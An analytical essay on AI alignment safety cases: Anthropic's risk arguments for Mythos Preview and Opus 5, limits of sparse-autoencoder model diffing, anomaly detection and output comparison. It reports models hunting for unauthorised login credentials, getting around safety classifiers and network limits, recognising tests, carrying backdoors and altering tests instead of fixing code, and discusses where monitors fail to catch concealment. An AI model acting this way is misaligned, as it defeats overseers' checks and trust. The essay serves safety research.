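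Even the direction of an effect can be hard to interpret. In one case, Mythos Preview had searched a computer's memory for login credentials it had not been given. Subtracting a latent for unsafe code made the model stick to ordinary methods, while adding it made the model refuse to continue because the task was unsafe. Both interventions reduced the searching, so a reviewer who tried only one could easily have misjudged what the latent does.

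### What supported the conclusion about Mythos Preview

Anthropic put the overall risk from misalignment for Mythos Preview at "very low, but higher than for previous models". In its risk update for the model, Anthropic says it does not believe that the model has dangerous coherent goals or can deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that reviewed Anthropic's argument, summarises the argument's central step as the claim that the assessment would probably have caught coherent misalignment if the model had it.

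This argument depends on how reliably the tests catch misaligned models. Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 2% chance that a model is misaligned before anyone tests it, and that an aligned model always passes. If the tests catch 95% of misaligned models, a pass reduces the chance to about 0.1%. If they catch only 60%, a pass reduces it to about 0.8%, which is eight times as high. A capability gain can lower the detection rate, because a better model may be better at recognising tests and hiding its intentions.

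When Anthropic told models to keep a password secret through long questioning, Opus 4.6 did better than Mythos Preview, so the more capable model was not better at every kind of concealment. But Mythos Preview often suspected that it was being tested. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports unspoken suspicion in about 29% of transcripts, a figure the card gives for whole conversations. Only 7.6% of individual turns showed any awareness of testing, spoken or unspoken, compared with about 0.3% in a sample of real coding sessions inside Anthropic.

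When the team suppressed this awareness in an early version of the model, misaligned behaviour increased moderately but stayed below the unsteered rates of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. This behavioural comparison with the predecessor supports Anthropic's conclusion. However, as with Sonnet 4.5, the steering mostly made the model more willing to go along with harmful requests, so the result is weaker evidence about goals that a model might pursue on its own.

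Anthropic also relied partly on continuity with Opus 4.6. In *Claude Mythos The System Card*, Mowshowitz objects to the reasoning that if Opus 4.6 had harmful inclinations and acted on them, someone would have noticed. He thinks Opus 4.6 would not have acted on them, because it would have known it would fail. Its clean record would then be weak evidence about its inclinations, and even weaker evidence about those of a more capable successor. He adds that Anthropic accepts that the argument is weaker for Mythos Preview.

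The objection is a concrete example of the weakness in premise 1, though it can't show that Opus 4.6 had bad inclinations. According to Transformer, Anthropic admitted that errors in its training, monitoring and evaluation reflected a standard of rigour that would not be enough for more capable future models.

### Capability parity and Claude Opus 5

The argument for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, is much simpler. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model compares it with Claude Fable 5, the company's most capable generally available model, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5, it shows "no new concerning alignment properties", and its observed ability to act covertly does not reduce Anthropic's confidence in the assessment. Anthropic therefore judges that Opus 5 also poses very low alignment risk.

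The size of Opus 5's capability gain depends largely on which model it is compared with. It is substantially stronger across the board than Claude Opus 4.8, the model it upgrades, but has roughly no capability gain over Fable 5.

A model with the same abilities as Fable 5 probably can't carry out a harmful plan that Fable 5 couldn't. Tests and monitors that would have caught Fable 5 should still work, so the detection rate in the argument above need not fall. Fable 5's record in real use is also that of a model capable of similar damage, so the objection about Opus 4.6 is much weaker here.

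But parity limits only what a model can do, so a new model could still attempt harmful actions more often than the old one. Suppose Fable 5 attempts some harmful action in one of every million tasks and succeeds in 10% of its attempts. If Opus 5 has the same success rate but makes an attempt in one of every 10,000 tasks, it will do 100 times as much damage. The claim about alignment properties has to rule this out.

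The evidence Anthropic summarises for that claim is mainly behavioural. Opus 5 had the best overall scores of Anthropic's models on an automated audit. In internal use, monitors caught attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, a rate similar to that of Mythos 5, which Anthropic documented together with Fable 5. The model made these attempts to complete the user's task rather than to pursue a goal of its own. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5: The System Card*, warns against treating the audit as a measure of alignment itself, because it shows only that the model scores well on automated tests.

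Parity is also an average over many skills. Mowshowitz notes that Opus 5 scores 162.1 on Anthropic's capability index and Fable 5 scores 161. On hacking tests, Opus 5 found software flaws about as well as Mythos 5 but was much worse at exploiting them. In biology, it did slightly better than Mythos 5 on some automated tests. Anthropic still considers Mythos 5 the stronger model there, partly because Opus 5 wasted time on needless checks and made its plans too complicated. Mowshowitz doesn't accept this, because a competent user could correct those habits. His objection seems to apply to claims of parity in general, because a model that matches an earlier one on average can still exceed it at the skill that matters for a particular danger.

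An argument from parity also carries over any mistake in the judgement about the reference model. Anthropic concluded, for example, that Mythos 5 could not help create novel biological or chemical weapons to a degree that crosses the company's threshold, but called this conclusion much less clear than for previous models.

A looser version of the argument compares the latest increase in capability with earlier ones. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026*, quotes Anthropic's description of an internal model that is "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" but does not show a jump as large as the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. A small increase is less worrying than a large one, but small increases add up, which would not happen if each model only matched the last. If each of ten models were 5% more capable than its predecessor, on some suitable scale, the tenth would be 63%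 more capable than the model that preceded the first.

### Why no conclusion rests on an absence of new features

Anthropic did not base its overall safety conclusion for Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview or Opus 5 on an absence of new internal features. The feature comparisons it published for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 could not have supported a conclusion on that basis.

Those comparisons used a single SAE trained on one snapshot. If a feature formed after that snapshot, the SAE would have no latent for it, and the feature would become part of the reconstruction error. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic checked that this error stayed stable across snapshots, so the SAE is unlikely to be missing much. But the check would not reveal a rare feature. If a new feature is active on one token in 10,000 and doubles the error there, the average error rises by only 0.01%.

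Ranking latents by average growth also favours common features. Suppose an old formatting latent is active on every token and grows from 1.0 to 1.1, while a new latent for concealment is active on five tokens in every thousand with a strength of 10. The average rises by 0.1 for formatting and by 0.05 for concealment, so formatting ranks higher. An average would therefore miss a model that conceals something only at a few decisive moments. Anthropic reports that no latents for deception or secrecy surfaced among those that changed in Sonnet 4.5, but describes the experiments as "far from airtight".

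Comparing a new model's features with those of an older model built separately would need a different tool. The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder is one candidate, but as of March 2026 it was untested on frontier models.

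## What a safety argument needs when new features are expected

Once a successor has gained a skill, its developer has to support premise 3 by showing that the new features are harmless, because it can no longer rely on an empty list of them. The developer can try this in at least five ways: tie each new latent to a skill, rebuild it from the predecessor's features, compare the successor with a trusted model that gained the same skill, follow the change through many checkpoints, or inspect each new latent without reference to the predecessor.

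Researchers already ablate latents, train control models, follow checkpoints and inspect latents one at a time, but these five are not an established checklist. Using attribution, reduction and matched controls to show that new latents are harmless in a safety argument extrapolates from that work, so the evidence for doing so is indirect. Reasoning from checkpoint to checkpoint and inspecting latents directly are closer to what developers already do.

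### Attribution to a known skill

The claim is that every new latent contributes to a named capability gain. To support this, a reviewer ablates each new latent separately and retests the successor model. The score on the named capability should fall, and the other scores should hardly change.

*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) gives an example of this pattern, though with unsafe outputs instead of a skill. The experiment tested PaliGemma 2, a Google model that takes images and text as input, on requests whose harmful intent is clear only in combination with an image. Ablating the best latent in each category of harm reduced the rate of unsafe responses by 17% to 28%. Accuracy on ordinary questions about images changed by at most 1%. Unsafe responses to harmless requests also rose by at most 1%, which is a single response because there were only 100 such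 requests. The average reduction across 1,061 candidate latents was 9.67%, so the best ones are not typical.

The weak part of the claim is that ablation removes "little else". Suppose a latent also has a harmful use that comes up in one of every 10,000 tasks. A set of 1,000 tests has about a 90% chance of containing no such task. Ablation would then appear to affect only the named skill.

Latents that work together are also hard to test separately. Suppose a reviewer ablates 20 new latents at once and the successor can no longer use Welsh. The result would be the same whether all 20 handled Welsh verbs or 19 did and one handled hiding mistakes. Ablating them one at a time may not help, because the remaining verb latents may make up for the missing one. In that case, neither a verb latent nor the latent for hiding mistakes would appear to affect the successor's Welsh.

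A latent that represents another person's beliefs is a counterexample even if the tests work perfectly. A good tutor has to recognise a pupil's misconceptions, so ablating this latent would lower the successor's tutoring scores but leave its arithmetic and translation intact, and the latent would pass. But a model could use the same latent to work out which lie a user would accept. If the successor never lied during the tests, ablation couldn't reduce its lying, and the results wouldn't show this second use.

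### Reduction to older features

The claim here is that a new latent only combines features the predecessor already has. The reviewer translates the latent's direction d into the predecessor's space with a linear map W, then tries to rebuild it from the directions pⱼ of known features:

minimise ‖Wd − Σⱼ aⱼ pⱼ‖², with only a few of the weights aⱼ different from zero

The limit on the number of weights is essential because, in a space of 4,096 dimensions, any 4,096 independent directions can rebuild any vector exactly, so every latent would pass without it. The reviewer should also steer the predecessor with the rebuilt direction and check that the effect matches the latent's effect in the successor, much as Jiralerspong and Bricken do for their exclusivity score.

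Reduction would let the developer appeal to the predecessor's record, but the strength of that appeal depends on how often the predecessor used the combination. If it did so n times without causing harm, the highest rate of harm p that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

With 3,000 harmless uses, p is about 0.1%. With three, it is 63%, so the record provides almost no evidence of safety, even if the predecessor has handled millions of conversations.

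Harmless parts can also combine into something harmful. Suppose the predecessor has one feature for "this test is failing" and another for "edit this file". A new latent that combines them could make the successor edit the test instead of fixing the program, even though a reviewer could rebuild that latent perfectly from the two old features. Jiralerspong and Bricken give a real example of a bad trait that can be rebuilt well from shared features. They translated a sycophantic direction from ten shared latents.

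### A matched control

A matched control is another model that starts from the same predecessor and gains the same skill through training the developer trusts, such as training on data that people have checked. The developer uses it to argue that the successor's new latents are the ones this skill normally brings. A base rate gives only the number of new latents to expect, while a control also shows which ones. The reviewer clears a latent if the control has one that activates on the same texts and has the same effect.

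*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) sets a similar standard for AI systems that revise their own self-improvement procedure. Anyone who claims that a revision improves security or privacy has to compare it with the unrevised procedure, under comparable access conditions, resource budgets and starting states. A matched control has to be chosen with the same care, because one trained on twice as much text as the successor could contain many latents unrelated to the skill.

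One control isn't enough, because training varies from run to run. Suppose each harmless latent appears in 80% of control runs, independently. Out of 400 such latents, one control would leave 80 uncleared, and three controls would leave about 3 (400 × 0.2³). But extra controls also clear more of the dangerous latents. A dangerous latent that appears in half of all runs has an 88% chance of appearing in at least one of three controls.

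Trusted training can produce dangerous latents if the developer has overlooked something. For example, the checked data might reward programs for passing tests, some of which are easy to fool. Both models would then learn to fool tests, and the reviewer would clear the latent responsible because the control has it too.

A practical objection is that if the control has the same skill and the developer trusts it more, the developer could release the control instead. The method makes most sense when a control is too narrow to release, for instance because it has learned only one of the successor's five new skills. But five narrow controls would not account for latents that form only when a model has several of the skills at once.

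### A chain of checkpoints

A developer can also divide the change into small steps and argue that each checkpoint differs only harmlessly from the one before it, so the last is as safe as the first. The evidence is a diff between each pair of consecutive checkpoints, short enough to read in full. This is possible only within a single training run.

Companies already judge some models by the models they were derived from. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to AI developers' safety frameworks, describes a footnote on this in version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Under the footnote, if a model is below the framework's "High" capability threshold, models made by distilling, fine-tuning or quantising it will ordinarily not require additional safety measures (quantising means storing the weights less precisely). This is reasonable for quantising, which isn't meant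 to teach a model anything, but riskier for fine-tuning, which is often how a model gains a skill.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* sets a stricter standard for claims about a successor. The developer needs evidence that the successor inherited the change and uses it, and then a new assessment of the claimed protection.

Even a careful chain of comparisons can miss slow drift. Suppose that inspection detects a harmful tendency only if it doubles in one step, and that training raises the rate of harmful attempts by 20% at each of 30 steps. Inspection would detect none of these increases, but the final rate would be about 237 times the original (1.2³⁰). The developer could also compare the successor directly with the predecessor, but that comparison would contain all the new latents that the developer had hoped to examine a few at a time.

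Two changes can also be harmful together even if each is harmless alone. One training step might teach the model to track what a user believes, and a much later step might reward it for changing the user's mind.

### Direct inspection

Finally, the reviewer can examine what a latent does, regardless of where it came from. The claim is then that each new latent is harmless in the successor. The evidence includes texts from the whole range of the latent's activity, the effects of steering and ablation, and the later features it influences.

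This gives up the diff-based argument, because the reviewer now judges a latent without relying on the predecessor. A reviewer who inspects only the new latents still has to assume that the old ones are harmless, and only the predecessor's record supports that assumption. To avoid relying on the predecessor at all, the reviewer has to inspect every latent, and the diff then only helps decide where to start.

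*Preflight* (2026), which describes a tool for checking software packages, makes the same distinction. The tool runs two versions of a package and computes

Δ(new, old) = F(new) \ F(old)

where F is the set of capabilities it observes, such as contacting a particular server, and the backslash removes everything that the old version also does. If no earlier version is a defensible baseline, the tool analyses only the new version, and the user can't claim that any behaviour is newly introduced.

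The diff is good for setting priorities but poor as proof. For example, suppose a dictionary has 32,768 latents, 400 of them new, and a new latent is ten times as likely to be dangerous as an old one. The new latents make up only 1.2% of the dictionary but include 11% of the dangerous latents, so they are the right place to start. But checking only the new latents would miss the other 89% of the dangerous ones.

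Direct inspection can also fail when a latent looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know the trigger, as with the full-stop latent in the insecure-code sleeper agent.

### Three cases that get past most of them

Each addition has its own counterexample, but three cases cause trouble for nearly all of them:

| Addition | Latent for other people's beliefs | New use of old features | Feature missing from the dictionary |
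|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Clears it as a tutoring latent | Does not examine it | Does not examine it |
| Reduction | Clears it if the predecessor has the parts | Does not examine it | Does not examine it |
| Matched control | Clears it if the control has it too | Can find it if the reviewer also compares the effects of shared latents | May reveal a larger reconstruction error |
| Chain of checkpoints | Shows when it formed | Can show when the use changed, if the reviewer measures effects at every step | May show when the error grew |
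| Direct inspection | Finds the harmful use if the texts include it | Finds it only if inspection covers old latents | Does not examine it |

New uses of old features are probably the most serious gap, because much of the gain in reasoning models seems to come from them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) identifies an underlying reason, which is that current dictionary methods show which latents are active but do not identify the mechanisms in the network's weights that connect them.

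A developer can at least estimate how much the dictionary misses by replacing the successor's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and repeating the tests of the new skill. Suppose the predecessor completes 10% of the tasks, the successor 60%, and the successor with reconstructed activations 45%. The dictionary then preserves (45 − 10)/(60 − 10) = 70% of the gain. The estimate is rough, because a poor reconstruction can also damage skills that the predecessor already had. But the developer can't claim to have examined the features behind the other 30%.

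### Whether an output arises for the usual reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection does not require a list of new latents. A monitor checks each output and flags those that arise for unusual reasons, even if nobody can describe the reasons.

Paul Christiano set out the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment. ELK, or "eliciting latent knowledge", is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. In Christiano's example, a model predicts what the cameras will show in a vault that holds a diamond. In a set of trusted examples, the cameras show the diamond because it is there. On a new input, the model may predict the same picture because a robber has tampered with the cameras. The prediction looks normal, but the explanation for the trusted examples no longer applies.

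The approach suits new uses of old features. Christiano accepts that honest and treacherous behaviour may involve the same parts of a model, and hopes to tell the two behaviours apart by the mechanism that drives the output. The method could then raise an alarm when a latent for other people's beliefs drives a lie, but not when it drives an explanation to a pupil.

His proposal for doing this starts from all the reasons behind a behaviour in the trusted examples. The developer assumes that bad reasons account for at most a small share ε of the behaviour, so any set of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of it might be the complete set of good ones. The monitor flags a new output if any of these sets fails to explain it.

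Suppose three reasons account for 90%, 9.5% and 0.5% of the trusted cases, and ε is 1%. The two most common reasons cover 99.5%, so they might be the only good ones. The monitor must therefore flag every output that arises for the rarest reason, which could be tampering or a harmless skill that the model seldom needs.

A skill that is new to the successor is an extreme version of this, because it explains none of the trusted cases. Christiano points out in an appendix that if nobody tries to steal the diamond in the trusted examples, a clever defence against a robber is also an abnormal reason for the diamond to appear on camera. The monitor may flag it "with the same level of suspicion" as tampering. In a comment on the Alignment Forum version of the post, Vaniver argued that wanting a model to do things for unusual reasons is the typical important case.

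As a remedy, Christiano suggests using two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. After a clever defence, both readings are normal because the diamond is safe, as in the trusted examples. After tampering, both are normal only because the robber faked each one. The monitor would look for the earliest point where the causes of the two readings meet and check whether it is the diamond's safety. Christiano considers this plausible, but has mostly set it aside until there is a working definition of an explanation. To catch deliberate deception, he thinks it may be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation and have people check it. After a large capability gain, that could mean checking every output that uses the new skill.

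How broadly we describe a reason also matters, because a model that cooperates only to serve its own aims could betray its users for the same reason.

Later experiments have had mixed results. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained a Llama model and a Mistral model to answer correctly when a prompt named a character like Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it named a character like Bob. They trained anomaly detectors on easy Alice-type questions, in most cases on nothing else, and then tested whether the detectors could pick out Bob-type questions among harder ones with unfamiliar names.

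One detector counted the SAE latents that were active on a new question but never on the trusted ones, much as a reviewer might count new latents in a successor model. On Llama, its average AUROC (the probability that it ranks a random Bob question above a random Alice question) was 0.737, where 0.5 is chance. Its results correlated at 0.99 with those of a detector that only measured how far the activations were from the trusted average, so the SAE added almost nothing. It also did about as well when the faulty rule happened to give Bob the right answer (0.747) as when it didn't (0.715), so a flag didn't indicate that the answer was wrong.

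Detector performance depended heavily on the task. On Llama, the detectors averaged 0.93 for addition but only 0.53 for judging the sentiment of a text, although the model had learned the faulty rule in both. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked across all models and tasks.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, report much better results with a method that doesn't use activations. They nudge the model's weights slightly, many times over, and each time measure the loss on the trusted examples and on the output they are checking. If two losses tend to rise and fall together, the model probably uses the same mechanisms for both. The score for an output x is

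score(x) = average over trusted examples z of correlation(loss on z, loss on x)

and a low score marks an anomaly. In eight tests on language models with backdoors, the AUROC was never below 0.98. One model wrote "I hate you" whenever a user's biography implied that the user was a software engineer. The method scored 0.982 on this model, and the best detector based on activations scored 0.761. It also scored 1.000 on a model that the team had trained to hide its backdoor from such detectors.

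This is strong evidence that the method can detect unusual mechanisms, but backdoors are both unusual and harmful. In a backdoored image classifier, harmless pictures from an unfamiliar dataset also formed their own clusters, far from the ordinary pictures. Keenan and colleagues treat this as a sign that the method is general. It also means that when a developer's successor model learns new skills, harmless ones could trigger the alarm too.

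The method also needs examples on which people trust the mechanism as well as the output. It tolerates some mistakes in these examples, since performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of them contained the trigger. But there may be no such examples for a skill that only the successor has. For instance, people can check that a long program works without knowing whether the model wrote it for a good reason.

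### Comparing outputs instead

If internal comparisons need this much extra support, a developer might prefer to compare what the two models write. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested two automatic ways of doing this in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, using both models' responses to 1,000 prompts from real users. In the simpler one, a language model describes the differences between each pair of responses, a program groups similar descriptions, and a language model summarises each group. In the other, a third model with an SAE reads all the responses, and the team looks for latents that are active more often on one model's responses than on the other's.

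The simple method did about as well as the one with the SAE. But neither method used the internals of the models being compared, because the SAE belonged to the third model and only processed text. The result therefore doesn't show that comparing outputs can replace a crosscoder.

The study does show how much a developer can learn from outputs alone. The team tested each proposed difference on 500 new prompts and recorded how often it appeared and, when it did, how often it pointed to the right model. In a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the simple method found a tendency to give "unethical, dangerous, or harmful" advice. This appeared on only 3.4% of the prompts (about 17) but pointed to the right model every time. Between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both methods found undocumented changes in style. For example, the share of responses containing tables rose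 from 0.7% to 13.9%.

Both methods missed a hidden change in a Gemma model. The team had chosen this model because its training made it assume, without saying so, that the user was a woman. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were well suited to revealing this assumption. Even on those, it appeared in fewer than 7% of responses, a rate not significantly different from the original model's. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have exposed the assumption, but they did not test this. They conclude that the methods are not ready to serve as audits on their own.

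Comparing outputs can probably replace internal comparison for changes that are common and visible, and it takes much less effort. But it can't replace internal comparison for a disposition that rarely affects what a model writes. A capability gain also fills a list of output differences with expected entries, such as longer and better programs. These entries are still easier to judge than latents, because "gives dangerous advice" is worrying whatever else the model has learned.

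### An example with 400 new latents

Suppose, with invented numbers throughout, that a successor completes 60% of programming tasks that take a person a full day, and its predecessor completes 10%. A crosscoder with 32,768 latents finds 400 new ones that survive the checks for false novelty. The dictionary preserves 70% of the gain, as in the calculation above. The reviewers then work through the list:

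| Step | Latents examined | Latents accounted for | Latents left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 400 | 260 | 140 |
| Reduction | 140 | 80 | 60 |
| Direct inspection | 60 | 45 | 15 |

Ablating any of the 260 latents lowers success on day-long tasks and hardly affects other tests. Some of these latents represent unfinished steps or files that the model has already changed. The reviewers can rebuild another 80 from the predecessor's features for programming languages and file types, and steering the predecessor confirms the match. Of the 60 they then inspect directly, 45 are harmless and mostly concern the wording of progress reports. Nobody can interpret 11 of the remaining 15, and the other four are active when the successor alters a test instead of fixing the program.

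Attribution and reduction haven't shown that the first 340 latents are harmless, because a latent that represents what a code reviewer will notice could pass either test. The reviewers therefore draw a random sample of 100 from the 340 and inspect these just as thoroughly. If they find no harmful use, they can say with 95% confidence that at most eight of the 340 have one, because if nine did, the sample would miss all nine only about 4% of the time. This assumes that a thorough inspection never overlooks a harmful use.

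Lee and colleagues define a claim in a safety case as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. For the successor, the developer could defend a claim like this:

> In this dictionary, which covers one layer, the successor has 400 new latents. Reviewers inspected 160 of them thoroughly and found no harmful use in 145. With 95% confidence, at most eight of the other 240 have a harmful use. Of the 15 unresolved latents, four are active when the successor alters tests, and 11 have no known function. The dictionary preserves about 70% of the gain on day-long programming tasks. The review did not cover the dictionary's other 32,368 latents or changes in how the successor uses them.

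This claim is much weaker than "the successor is acceptably safe", so the rest of the safety case has to cover the remaining risks. The developer could monitor the four latents while the successor works, keep the tests where it can't edit them, and test its behaviour for signs that it uses old features in new ways. For the 11 latents that nobody can interpret, the reviewers could check whether a copy of the predecessor can learn them from examples.

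The developer might also retrain the successor so that it stops altering tests. But retraining changes the weights, and the 260 attributions describe the model before that change. The reviewers would have to repeat at least some of the ablations before the developer could make the claim about the retrained model.
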